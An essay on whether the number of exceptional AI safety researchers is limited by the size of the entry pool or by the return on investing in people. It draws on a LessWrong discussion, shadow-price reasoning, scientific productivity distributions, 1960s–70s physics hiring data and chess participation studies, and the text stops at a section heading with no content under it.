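# What limits the supply of exceptional AI safety researchers: the size of the pool or the return on investing in people

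## What does it mean to say that the pool, or the return on investment, is the limit?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical. Researchers try to train systems that do what their developers intend (alignment), work out what goes on inside a trained model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, and design safeguards that hold up even if a model works against its operators. Others study the laws, standards and institutions that might govern AI. Safety researchers work at the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at non-profit research groups, universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some work alone on philanthropic grants.

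Many of these employers say they cannot find enough very good researchers. MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers with AI safety mentors for a few months, regularly asks them whom they would hire. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a pseudonym) interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. When MATS held 23 more interviews in late 2025, interviewees complained most about a lack of senior people who could supervise juniors.

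Exceptional AI safety researchers may be scarce because too few people enter the field for many outstanding ones to be among them. Alternatively, enough people with the potential may already be in the field, but the return on developing and demonstrating their skill may be too low for them or a funder to invest the years and money required. Wider recruitment is the remedy if the pool is too small, but if the return is too low, it mostly adds people in whom nobody invests.

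### An argument about the top 20

Both explanations came up in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety write. It began when one participant complained that policy work, AI research and similar careers all require several years of résumé-building before anyone will pay for the work, and argued that these fields therefore cannot really be short of people.

Some replies disputed the facts, on the grounds that many people with no earlier safety research, some with little background in machine learning, had gone from MATS to jobs at safety organisations or had founded their own. Another reply disputed the inference. An employer can turn away nearly everyone and still lack people if nearly everyone falls short of what the work needs. On this view, having ten times as many people as good as the 20 best safety researchers would make a huge difference.

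One participant answered that nobody knows in advance who the best 20 will be, so to get one of them, a funder has to back many candidates and wait. Judging by history, the participant estimated that the wait would be about five years and guessed that it could be ten. Funders usually try people out for one or two years, and the reason given for not paying for longer was mostly a lack of money.

Nobody in the exchange offered data for the five-year or ten-year figures, though much depends on them. A funder who can pay for 300 researcher-years could support 150 people for two years each or 60 people for five. If skill takes five years to show, the larger programme would end before any of its 150 members had shown what they can do, and drawing them from a bigger pool would not help.

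The side that stressed money then proposed two thought experiments:

- Suppose MATS grew tenfold overnight, so that its next cohort had 1,000 people. Would the field change dramatically? They thought not.
- Suppose instead that the budgets of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, two philanthropic funders of AI safety work, grew tenfold. They thought that this would change the field dramatically.

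The enlarged cohort tests the pool explanation because it increases the number of newcomers without changing what happens to them afterwards. If the number of newcomers were the limit, there should be many more outstanding researchers some years later. The enlarged budgets test the return-on-investment explanation. If promising people disappear from the field because nobody can afford to fund them for long enough, more money should help more of them become outstanding researchers, even without any extra recruits.

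Neither experiment separates the two explanations well. MATS says it places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so at the same ratio 1,000 fellows would need more than 800 mentors, and afterwards they would look for work among employers who had not expanded. If little came of such a cohort, the cause could be a shortage of mentors or jobs, and the pool explanation might still be right about a field that had enough of both. In the budget experiment, a dramatic effect would fit either explanation, because money can also enlarge the pool. One participant agreed that tenfold budgets would transform the field, especially if funders could also judge more grants and if more of the money went to introductory courses, which bring in newcomers. A better pair of experiments would multiply the entrants while mentors and jobs grew in proportion and support per person stayed the same,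 and, separately, multiply the years of support while the number of entrants stayed the same.

An earlier post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, had already described money as scarce. It reported secondhand that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford every grant it wanted to make, and left open whether this would last. The constraint has since changed, at least for one very large funder. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion of AI grants from its main partner in 2026, and one of its staff argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the shortage is now of people who can decide where to give it. A participant in the LessWrong exchange had already suspected that funders had set money aside and could not spend it fast enough.

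### A standard and a rank

The exchange's phrase "ten times more top-20 researchers" cannot be taken literally, because there are always 20 people in the top 20. An *exceptional researcher* here therefore means someone whose research skill is above a fixed, very high level.

Suppose we set that level at the skill of today's twentieth-best safety researcher, so that 20 people now meet it. If 70 people meet it in some later year, the field has 70 exceptional researchers, 50 of them outside the top 20. If instead 12 of today's 20 leave and nobody else improves, only eight exceptional researchers remain, and 12 weaker people move up to complete the top 20. The top 20 always has 20 members, however good they are, so its size doesn't measure the supply of exceptional researchers.

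The original claim avoided this difficulty because "as good as the top 20" compares people with today's best researchers. The claim that it takes five years to reveal oneself as a top-20 researcher is less clear, because it mixes how long a person needs to show great skill with how many rivals are better. In a field that grows quickly, someone could reach today's standard in three years and never make the top 20.

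The *pool* is everyone who enters the field or seriously tries to. It includes a gifted applicant whom every employer rejects, but not a gifted physicist who has never thought of working on AI safety. Persuading the physicist to apply would make the pool larger. One participant in the exchange suspected that recruiters pass over able people whose résumés look unimpressive, and proposed paid work trials of a month or two and more frequent calls to personal references. If the suspicion is right, the field is losing exceptional researchers who are already in the pool, and a recruitment drive would put more people through the same flawed hiring process. Another participant agreed that poor hiring does harm but doubted that money could easily fix it.

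### Whose return?

*Return on investment* means what an investor gains relative to what the investment costs. In the making of a researcher there are two investors.

One investor is the person who spends years building skill. That person mainly gives up salary in the meantime, and also risks ending up with a skill that no employer wants. In return they get pay, standing, interesting work and, for many in this field, the belief that they are reducing a danger. The other investor is the funder or employer, which pays for stipends, computing, mentors' time and the work of selecting applicants, and gets research in return if it chose well.

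The complaint about years of résumé-building concerns the researcher's return, because researchers do that work before anyone pays them. The complaint about trials that end too early concerns the funder's return. A policy can raise one return while lowering the other. A five-year grant raises the researcher's return by covering a large cost, but it raises the funder's return only if the added years develop or reveal enough added skill to justify the expense. Higher salaries at AI companies make skill more rewarding to acquire, but they may also lower a charity's return on training people if its best trainees then leave for other work.

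A simple identity shows how the pool and the return fit together. Let N be the number of people in the pool and q the share of them who become exceptional. The number of exceptional researchers is then

E = N × q.

Recruitment affects N, while longer support, better mentoring and more careful selection affect q. The pool is the limit if E would rise most from increasing N with investment per person unchanged, and the return is the limit if E would rise most from increasing the return on investing in people. A higher return raises N as well as q, because a career that pays better also attracts more applicants. q may also change as N grows, because the next thousand entrants may be more or less able than the last thousand.

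### What counts as a constraint

One participant in the exchange objected to the vocabulary of limits because it suits a factory line, where every item has to pass through every machine, so the slowest machine sets the output and speeding up the others gains nothing. AI safety obviously does not work like that, the participant argued, because adding either money or able people gets more work done. Someone who calls the field short of talent can only mean that a little more talent would help more than a little more of anything else, and this weaker claim needs evidence. The gains might be nearly equal, and they ought to be, because funders regularly choose between training newcomers and paying for research, and sensible funders keep moving money to wherever it does more good.

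The strict case is easiest to see in chemistry. *Constraints & Slackness Reasoning Exercises* starts from one mole (a standard amount) of salicylic acid and two moles of acetic anhydride, which combine one to one to make aspirin. The output is the smaller of the two amounts:

aspirin = min(1, 2) = 1 mole.

With one mole of acid and two of anhydride, another mole of acid doubles the output, while another mole of anhydride adds nothing. The acid is the *binding constraint* in the strict sense, the only input whose increase would raise output. Once that mole of acid is added, there are two moles of each, and output rises only if both increase. If fellows and mentors combined in this way, a cohort of 1,000 fellows could disappoint without more mentors, even in a field that badly needed more fellows.

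In the weak sense, a binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, even though increasing other inputs would also raise it. The formula E = N × q fits this sense because increasing either N or q raises E.

Another participant replied that the line between the two cases was too sharp. Optimisation theory describes both with one quantity, the *shadow price* of a constraint, which is the rate at which the best attainable output rises as the constraint loosens slightly. If V(b₁, …, bₙ) is the best output under limits b₁ to bₙ, the shadow price of limit i is the derivative ∂V/∂bᵢ. A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero. The Stanford course notes *Duality* introduce the theory with a factory that builds cars and trucks under limits on capacity, and an invented version of that example illustrates the shadow prices.

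Suppose a car needs two hours of stamping and one of assembly, and a truck needs one hour of stamping and two of assembly. Each week the factory has 90 hours of stamping and 90 of assembly, and its paint shop can handle 100 vehicles. A car earns $4,000 and a truck $5,000. The best plan is to make 30 cars and 30 trucks, which earn $270,000. With one more hour of assembly and a slightly different mix of vehicles, the factory would earn $2,000 more, so $2,000 is the shadow price of assembly. The shadow price of stamping is $1,000. The shadow price of paint shop capacity is zero, since the factory makes only 60 vehicles. Stamping and assembly therefore both limit earnings, assembly more than stamping. The line with one slowest machine is the special case in which only one shadow price is above zero.

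So the reply seems right about the word "constraint", which can reasonably describe an input with a high shadow price even when other inputs have positive prices too. But someone still has to provide evidence that this input's shadow price is much higher than the rest.

A shadow price also leaves out what the extra input costs, so an input with a high shadow price can still be a poor investment. Suppose another hour of assembly costs $1,600 and another hour of stamping costs $500. Assembly then returns $1.25 per dollar and stamping returns $2, so the manager should buy stamping first, although assembly is the tighter constraint. Similarly, one more exceptional researcher could be worth more to AI safety than any other single addition, but a recruitment drive could still be a poor use of money if it had to bring in and train hundreds of people to find that one.

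If funders always bought whatever returned most per dollar, the returns on their options would in time become close to equal, as the sceptic about constraints expected. Real funders may not come close to this. If exceptional skill takes five years to show, they are dividing this year's money before they can see how most of their recent choices turned out. A funder with too few grantmakers also cannot move money freely, even when it knows where the money should go.

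Shadow prices also hold only for small changes, which matters for the two thought experiments. In the invented factory, each added hour of assembly is worth $2,000 only until assembly reaches 180 hours. At that point the factory builds only trucks, stamping limits production, and another hour of assembly is worth nothing. A tenfold increase in the cohort or the budget is large enough to pass such a point, so the next 50 fellows could help a great deal even if 900 more would not.

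## How many exceptional researchers should a larger pool contain?

Suppose more people enter a research field and each gets as much time, money and mentoring as earlier entrants did. The number of exceptional researchers they add depends on how much skill varies between people and on whether the newcomers are as able as those already there. Nobody has a direct measure of research skill, so most of the evidence comes from counts of papers and citations.

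### How unequal scientists' output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka published a study of 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts*, covering 1907 to 1916. He found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n² (*Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*). More generally, the number of authors with n papers is about 1/nᵃ of the number with one paper, where a is often nearly 2 (Black, *Lotka's law*). With a = 2, a field that has 100 authors of a single paper has about 25 authors of two, 11 of three and one of ten. If nobody writes more than ten, the field has about 155 authors and 294 papers, and the 19 authors with at least four papers each wrote 38% of the total.

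Statisticians call such a relationship a *power law*. It has a very long tail, but Lotka's evidence about the tail is weak. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that he had severely truncated his data at the prolific end, the end that matters here.

In 1957, William Shockley found a different curve in publication records from laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Output per person was *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so most people publish little and a few publish many times the average. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) plots a typical case in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small group wrote a large part of the papers.

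Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several steps and a failure at any one of them means no paper. The scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal asks for. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of clearing these eight hurdles, the person's rate of publication is proportional to

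p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the eight hurdles, and no better at the rest, publishes eight times as much, while someone who is 25% better at all eight publishes about six times as much. Because output is a product of these abilities, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so output tends towards a lognormal one. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, derived the same result for any task with many independent subtasks. They also showed that a lognormal distribution with a wide spread can look like a power law over a certain range, so Lotka's and Shockley's data may conflict less than their formulas do.

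Some researchers hope to infer why output is unequal from the shape of its distribution. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* sorts distributions of individual output into four types and assigns each a different mechanism. This works only if one can tell the types apart. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), power laws and lognormals are notoriously difficult to distinguish, though lognormals usually seem to fit somewhat better. The article summarises Benjamin Todd and Max Daniel's informal review of research in several fields. They think it is more useful to ask what share of all output comes from the top 10% or 1%.

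They found that in many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. For citations, income, media sales and startup profits, the top 10% account for between a third and nearly all of the total. In one sample of startups from the investment programme Y Combinator, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. Science is one of the more unequal fields, and the top 1% of scientists differ more from one another than scientists in general do.

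### Why output is not skill

Paper counts can mislead about skill, even apart from the effects of luck. *The Science of Science* cites a study of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published in every one of those years, but they produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. These percentages don't measure the group's share of skill. Technicians in some fields are named on hundreds of papers whose ideas came from others, and some authors split one result into several publications. *Productivity of a Scientist* rates the number of papers as the least predictive of the common measures of scientific excellence.

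Citations come closer to what we want, but they depend on luck as well as the scientist. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using the publications of 2,887 physicists and data on scientists in other fields. Physicists tend to write more papers early in their careers. After allowing for this, Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was as likely to come late in their sequence of papers as early.

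If luck explained everything, each paper's impact would be a random draw from the impacts of all papers by all scientists, and two people who had written equally many papers would have the same prospects. The data did not fit this, because physicists with a very highly cited paper also tended to have more citations on their other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore wrote the impact c of a paper as

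c = Q × p,

where p is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone, and Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of such measures, gives the formula for estimating Q:

Q = exp(⟨log c⟩ − μₚ).

Here ⟨log c⟩ is the average logarithm of the citations to the scientist's papers, and μₚ is the average logarithm of luck. Suppose one scientist's three papers have 10, 40 and 160 citations, and another's have 5, 20 and 80. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives typical values of 40 and 20 citations, so the first scientist's Q is twice as high whatever μₚ is.

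The average removes luck only if there are enough papers. For illustration, if the standard deviation of luck between papers were twice that of Q between people on the logarithmic scale, differences in Q would account for 20% of the variance in citations to single papers, 50% in four-paper averages and 86% in 25-paper averages. One excellent first paper would then be weak evidence of an exceptional researcher, which lends some support to the claim in the LessWrong exchange that exceptional skill takes years to show.

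Q reportedly predicts later citations and prizes. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted a model with the same three parts (number of works, Q and luck) to careers outside science, with consistent results. So something about individuals does seem to persist, though it need not be skill. "This is not a measure of the quality of a scientist", Sinatra said in Northeastern University's *New study*, because Q describes how other scientists perceive the work and may partly reflect where someone studied, where they live and even their gender. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that the Q model describes differences between people and was not designed to capture how the impact of one person's work changes during a career. If such changes are large, a person may meet a high standard in some years but not in others.

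A more radical objection is that the pattern Sinatra and colleagues explained with Q could arise without any differences in talent. In an older model, scientists writing a paper cite several earlier papers at random and copy some of their references. Papers with many citations then collect more, because they appear in more reference lists. The findings on physicists contradict the original model, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that an upgraded version could also produce the pattern.

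Copying references is one form of *cumulative advantage*, in which each success makes the next one more likely. In a simple model, an urn starts with one ball for each of two equally able researchers. Each time a ball is drawn, its owner gets a citation, and the ball is returned with a new one for the same owner. After ten draws, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so one researcher has at least nine of the ten citations in 36% of cases, compared with 2% if a coin toss decided each citation. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, showed that processes of this general kind lead to a family of distributions with an inverse-square law as a limiting case. A field could therefore obey Lotka's law even if all its members were equally skilled.

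How much of this happens in real science is less clear. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on whether a small elite advances science, describes a test by Azoulay and colleagues of scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The appointment brings prestige, but it cannot improve papers already published. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained no citations from it, compared with papers by similar scientists. Those published in the year just before gained about three each, and this effect shrank to about one after ten years. Prestige seems to do little for the citations of people who are already established. The test does not cover the effect advantage may have earlier in a career, for instance when a first grant pays for the work that wins the second.

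The best evidence for lasting differences in ability comes from before anyone has a scientific reputation. 80,000 Hours reports that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, predict later publications. Todd guesses that future output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but less so than past output suggests. That seems to me a reasonable way to read citations too, because part of their tail comes from luck and part from advantage, so skill should have a shorter tail than citations do.

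### Counting people above a fixed standard

The pool model is E = N × q. If newcomers resemble earlier entrants, q stays the same as the pool grows, so ten times as many entrants should give ten times as many exceptional researchers. This holds for any distribution of skill, however long its tail, because the shape of the distribution affects only the size of q.

Skill has no natural unit, so we can choose a scale on which it follows a normal distribution. If skill is lognormal, for example, we can use its logarithm, which doesn't change who is above a given standard. If we set the standard for "exceptional" at three standard deviations above the average, about 0.135% of people exceed it. A pool of 1,000 should then contain about 1.35 exceptional researchers, and a pool of 10,000 about 13.5.

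These are averages, and the actual number in a small pool can easily be quite different. A pool of 1,000 has a 26% chance of containing no exceptional researchers and a 15% chance of containing three or more. Two small fields could therefore draw on equally able people and still have very different numbers of exceptional researchers. In a pool of 10,000, the chance of finding none is about one in 700,000.

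### How good the best one is

A larger pool also has a better best member, but how much better depends heavily on the shape of the tail of the skill distribution. Let S(x) be the share of people with skill above x. The best of N people usually has skill near the x where N × S(x) = 1, the level we expect just one person to exceed.

For a normal distribution measured in standard deviations from the average, S(x) shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Solving for x gives

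x ≈ √(2 ln N).

For a power law, S(x) = x^(−α) if we measure skill in multiples of the lowest value, and so

x ≈ N^(1/α).

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. In the normal pool, the expected best member is 3.24 standard deviations above the average when N is 1,000 and 3.85 when N is 10,000. The approximation gives 3.72 and 4.29, which are too high at these sizes, but the increase is about right. On a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the expected best score would rise from 149 to 158.

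| Distribution of skill | Best member after the pool grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 standard deviations higher |
| Lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm | about 1.8 times as high |
| Power law, α = 3 | about 2.2 times as high |
| Power law, α = 2 | about 3.2 times as high |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10 times as high |

Lotka's inverse-square law corresponds to the last row. The number of authors with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², so the number with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n, which makes α equal to 1. The most prolific of 1,000 authors should then have around 600 papers, and the most prolific of 10,000 around 6,000. Paul Erdős, arguably the most prolific mathematician of the twentieth century, wrote or co-wrote 1,475. The law therefore cannot hold for the most prolific authors, and the lower rows of the table probably overstate the advantage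 of large pools.

If ability is normally distributed, a pool ten times larger has a leader who is only slightly better, but it still has ten times as many people above the old standard. Someone who judges the field by its leader could therefore easily misjudge the effect of growth. The leader's level matters most if progress depends on one person solving a problem that nobody else can solve, but the number of exceptional researchers matters more if there are many hard problems to work on at once.

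### When later entrants differ from earlier ones

All of this assumes that newcomers are as able as the people who came before them. They may be less able, because people do not enter a field in random order (*entry selection*). The people best suited to the work may notice the field first, and employers or graduate schools that take the strongest candidates first reach weaker ones as they add places.

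Suppose that 100,000 people might ever enter a field and that 135 of them would be above the standard. If they entered strictly in order of ability, the first 135 entrants would include every exceptional researcher, and further growth would add none. If the order had nothing to do with ability, the number of exceptional researchers would rise in proportion to the pool. Real fields presumably fall between these extremes.

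Even a moderately lower average among newcomers greatly reduces the number of exceptional researchers they add. If the pool grows from 1,000 to 10,000 as before, but the 9,000 newcomers average half a standard deviation lower with the same spread, the standard is 3.5 standard deviations above their average and only 0.023% of them reach it. They add about 2.1 exceptional researchers instead of 12, for a total of about 3.4 instead of 13.5.

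| Average of the 9,000 newcomers, compared with the first 1,000 | Exceptional newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 lower | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 lower | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| The same | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.25 higher | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 higher | 55.9 | 57.2 |

The normal curve falls steeply far from its centre, so the effect is large and grows as the standard rises. A gap of half a standard deviation cuts the share of newcomers who meet the standard by a factor of 3.7 if the standard is two standard deviations above the original average, by 5.8 if it is three, and by 9.3 if it is four. A recruitment drive could therefore produce many competent researchers but very few exceptional ones.

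A field that first recruited from a few universities and later recruits from everywhere may get newcomers who are less able on average but more varied. If the newcomers average half a standard deviation lower but their spread is 17% wider, the share of them above the standard is the same as in the original group. If their spread is 25% wider, they add about 23 exceptional researchers, nearly twice as many as newcomers identical to the first 1,000 would. A falling average among applicants is therefore poor evidence that the supply of exceptional people has run out.

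### Price's square root

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price claimed that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, so doubling the good ones would require four times as many scientists overall. He also thought that the cost of science rises as the square of the number of scientists. If both are right, twice as many good scientists would cost 16 times as much.

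If this is right, growing the pool is an inefficient way to get exceptional researchers, but it should not be taken as settled. In their foreword to the 1986 edition of Price's book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield remark that Price liked to speak of "laws" where others would speak of hypotheses. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested for this slower growth in American physics and did not find it.

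Entry selection could produce a slowdown much like the one Price described. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold larger pool has √10, or about 3.2, times as many good scientists, so the 1.35 in the example would become 4.3. That is the result if newcomers average 0.41 standard deviations below the first group. The gap of half a standard deviation gives slightly fewer, 3.4. For the rule to still hold if the pool grew tenfold again, to 100,000, the 90,000 new people would have to average 0.71 standard deviations below the original group. The rule therefore requires entrants to keep getting weaker at a particular rate, and there is no obvious reason why every science should follow that pattern.

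Another possible source of the square root is the definition of a good scientist. Price also proposed that the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers, so ten people would do so in a field of 100 authors and 100 people in a field of 10,000. If "good" means belonging to this group, the number of good scientists grows as a square root by definition. But the group is the top 10% of the small field and the top 1% of the large one, so this count has much the same flaw as counting the top 20.

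The rule about papers does not follow from Lotka's law either. In the example with 155 authors, the square root is about 12, but the 12 most prolific authors wrote only 28% of the papers, and it takes 32 authors to reach half. Under Lotka's law, the share of authors with at least ten papers stays the same as the field grows, so the number of such authors grows in proportion to the field.

### What could make later entrants better

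The lower rows of the entry-selection table are plausible. Early entrants to a small field are often the people who happened to hear of it, and they may not be the most capable people for the work. If hearing of the field early had nothing to do with ability, the people who joined as awareness spread would be about as capable as the first group, and the number of exceptional researchers would grow in proportion to the pool. It would grow faster than the pool if word of the field had not at first reached the places where the most capable people study and work, or if those people were the most likely to join once they heard.

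Pay can also affect who joins a field. People with great ability often have well-paid alternatives, so they give up more than others by joining a badly paid field. Shockley noticed that pay in research varies far less than output. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, the best-paid staff earn at most 50–100% more than their peers, while a few advantages at separate hurdles can multiply a person's output by eight. A field that began to pay much more for outstanding work might attract people more able than its founders. A general rise in salaries has a less certain effect because it attracts people of every level of ability, so average ability could rise or fall.

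Risk has a similar effect. A new field may have few permanent jobs, and its skills may be worth little elsewhere. Someone who could have a secure career in physics or software gives up more by joining than someone without that option. The first entrants may then be people with unusual conviction or savings, and more able but more cautious people may follow once there are stable jobs.

In 1972, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole suggested that physics might lose little if it trained far fewer people, because they believed university departments could recognise applicants with high potential and would mostly turn away borderline cases. But in the passage that Nintil quotes, they worried that a shrinking science might lead some very bright people to choose other careers, since prestige, working conditions and perceived opportunities attract such people to an occupation. By the same reasoning,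 a growing field may attract better applicants if it offers good posts, but may put off the people it most wants if many trained researchers are left competing for a few posts.

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the average skill of entrants would roughly double or halve the total in the table, but it would be hard to detect. Even with a perfect test of skill, the averages of two random samples of 120 entrants from identical pools would typically differ by about 0.13 standard deviations by chance. Real tests are much less accurate, and changes in who applies to MATS can give only a rough idea of which row of the table AI safety is in.

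## Have growing sciences produced proportionally more top researchers?

American physics in the 1960s and 1970s provides something close to a natural experiment on pool size. University departments hired new physicists at a rapidly rising rate, then cut hiring just as sharply. If a field takes in weaker people as it expands, the physicists hired during the boom should have done worse than those hired during the cutback.

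### Physics in boom and slump

In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer found no sign of the slowdown Price had predicted. They counted the new assistant professors in PhD-granting physics departments each year from 1963 to 1975 and checked whether each person's work had been cited within three years of the appointment. They limited the measure to *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*, which existed throughout the period, because new journals would have added citations regardless of the work's quality.

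The share of each cohort with at least one citation (q in E = N × q) stayed roughly constant as cohort size (N) rose and fell. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to advance knowledge through published research is a linear function of the number who enter science.

But their q is the share of people who receive at least one citation, which is a very low bar. Of the professors hired between 1963 and 1965, 376 people, or 45%, received no citation in 11 years, so those who clear the bar are roughly the better half of a cohort. A steady q is therefore weak evidence about the far end of the distribution. Suppose that half of one cohort clears the bar and that the next cohort is weaker by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share with a citation then falls from 50% to 46%, while the share more than three standard deviations above the first cohort's mean falls by 28%. Most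 readers would still call the share with a citation constant, and chance alone could easily produce that change between two cohorts of about 280 people, the size these figures imply.

It may also have become easier to get one citation, so a constant share of cited physicists could hide a slow decline in quality. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that the share of papers with no citation in their first two years has fallen steadily in every discipline it covers. Using only two journals removes the effect of new journals, but not the effect of longer reference lists or more papers in existing journals.

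According to a National Academies report on American physics, student enrolment and federal research grants surged in the early 1960s, and new PhDs quickly filled the posts this created. N in this study therefore depended on funding and posts as well as on how many people wanted to be physicists. When hiring fell, departments could be more selective, so the share of their recruits with a citation should have risen if they could recognise the best applicants, but it did not. Perhaps departments could not tell who would do well, or some of the ablest people went elsewhere once posts became scarce. Cole and Meyer linked a decline in the number of talented young physicists to the tighter job market.

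The physics record is decent evidence that expansion did not bring in large numbers of incompetent people, but it doesn't show whether the number of exceptional physicists grew in proportion to the field.

### Does progress rest on a small elite?

Cole had once argued for nearly the opposite policy. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), he and Jonathan Cole tested the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's claim that much of experimental science was the work of men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (as translated in The Spectator, 1972). The Coles took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. Physicists at nine leading departments made up 21% of the profession and received 60% of the citations. Those with at least one award made up 26% and received 70%. Less important papers also relied heavily on the work of eminent physicists.

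The Coles then asked whether physics needed the scientists outside its elite. Nearly half of the papers that *Physical Review* published in 1963 were cited at most once in 1966. Some 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but the Coles thought other people could easily have done it. They argued that Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace, but that a scientist cited once in one of his papers would not be. They suggested only tentatively that fewer scientists might suffice. The Spectator made the stronger claim that only a minority of scientists contribute to progress at all.

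Even if a small elite does nearly all the important work, shrinking the field could still lose some of that elite. If exceptional people are a fixed share of entrants and nobody can identify them beforehand, halving the number of entrants halves the number of exceptional people. The Coles' proposal would work only if departments could turn away applicants without losing the exceptional ones. Departments had a chance to do that when physics hiring slumped, but Cole and Meyer concluded that their data did not support the 1972 assumption.

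Later studies mostly agree with the Coles about who cites whom. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) sorted about 868,000 papers from 2003, and the 9.8 million references in them to papers published since 1996, into six classes by citation count. In all four broad fields, papers in the top 1% drew more of their references from earlier top-1% papers than less-cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the social sciences and the physical sciences, which included computer science.

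Bornmann and colleagues checked whether scientists simply cite whatever is already famous by repeating the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, whose later success the scientists citing them could hardly have known. They found almost the same pattern. Those scientists could still have recognised a famous name or cited their own earlier work. More fundamentally, a reference list leaves out much of what Ortega had in mind, such as technical support. Bornmann and colleagues also point out that top papers often cite medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

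*Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) also complicates the elitist reading. It counts the citations earlier work had when new research began to build on it, rather than its eventual total. Papers that later became highly cited often had very few citations at that point. John Goodenough's work had fewer than 15 when experimenters took it up in the mid-1990s, and both his papers and theirs later became very influential. Goodenough was hardly mediocre, so the example does not support the Ortega hypothesis, but a funder who backed only the most-cited researchers at the time could have missed him.

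### Chess, where skill has a number

Chess avoids many of these problems because every tournament player has a rating based on results against other rated players. Researchers have used these ratings to ask whether the best men outperform the best women partly because far more men play. The comparison is relevant here because the two groups are pools of very different size.

Charness and Gerchak's 1996 article *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* showed that, for several common distributions, the expected level of the best player rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time the number of players grows tenfold. (For the normal distribution, the rise is 0.61 when the number grows from 1,000 to 10,000.) The differences this rule predicts between men and women and between countries were very close to the actual ones.

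*Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), by Merim Bilalić and three co-authors, made a more detailed comparison using a German list of more than 120,000 players. Only 5.82% of them were women, as ChessBase's *Explaining male predominance in chess* notes. If about 113,000 men and 7,000 women were drawn from the same normal distribution of ability, the hundredth-best man would be about 0.9 standard deviations better than the hundredth-best woman. Bilalić and his co-authors calculated that the difference in numbers would produce 96% of the observed gap between the top 100 men and the top 100 women.

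A later study by the psychologist Robert Howard reopened the question. *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2* recounts that the grandmaster Nigel Short quoted it to support his claim that participation rates cannot explain the gap. The 96% figure from Bilalić and his co-authors is also sensitive to the exact shape of the distribution's tail, where there are the fewest people to check it against. The hundredth-best man is in the top 0.1% of his group, and a distribution can look normal for almost everyone and still have a slightly longer or shorter tail.

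*Sex differences in chess performance* also found rating differences between men and women in tournament data that participation did not explain, and women's ratings varied with age and practice. Some researchers suggest that men and women respond differently to competitive pressure, or that worrying about confirming a stereotype, known as stereotype threat, may make people play worse. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* reviews both ideas.

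National Geographic's *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?* discusses a further objection, that the size of the female pool may itself reflect ability if weaker players give up more often. Two decades of US Chess Federation records on young players give this only limited support. Girls leave at higher rates than boys, but their departures have no net effect on the rating gap, most of which is already there when players first get a rating. Some evidence also suggests that this initial gap is modestly smaller where more local girls play, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the ablest people always entered first.

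The chess studies support the basic statistics of the pool model and show how easily differences in the number of players can look like differences in talent. But research differs from chess. A newcomer can join a chess club cheaply, play hundreds of games and find out fairly quickly how good they are, without a mentor or a salary. In research, the same tenfold growth could leave each person with much less support. New researchers also compete with established ones for mentors, reviewers and readers, whereas extra club players don't make a grandmaster play worse.

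### Do more researchers mean more breakthroughs?

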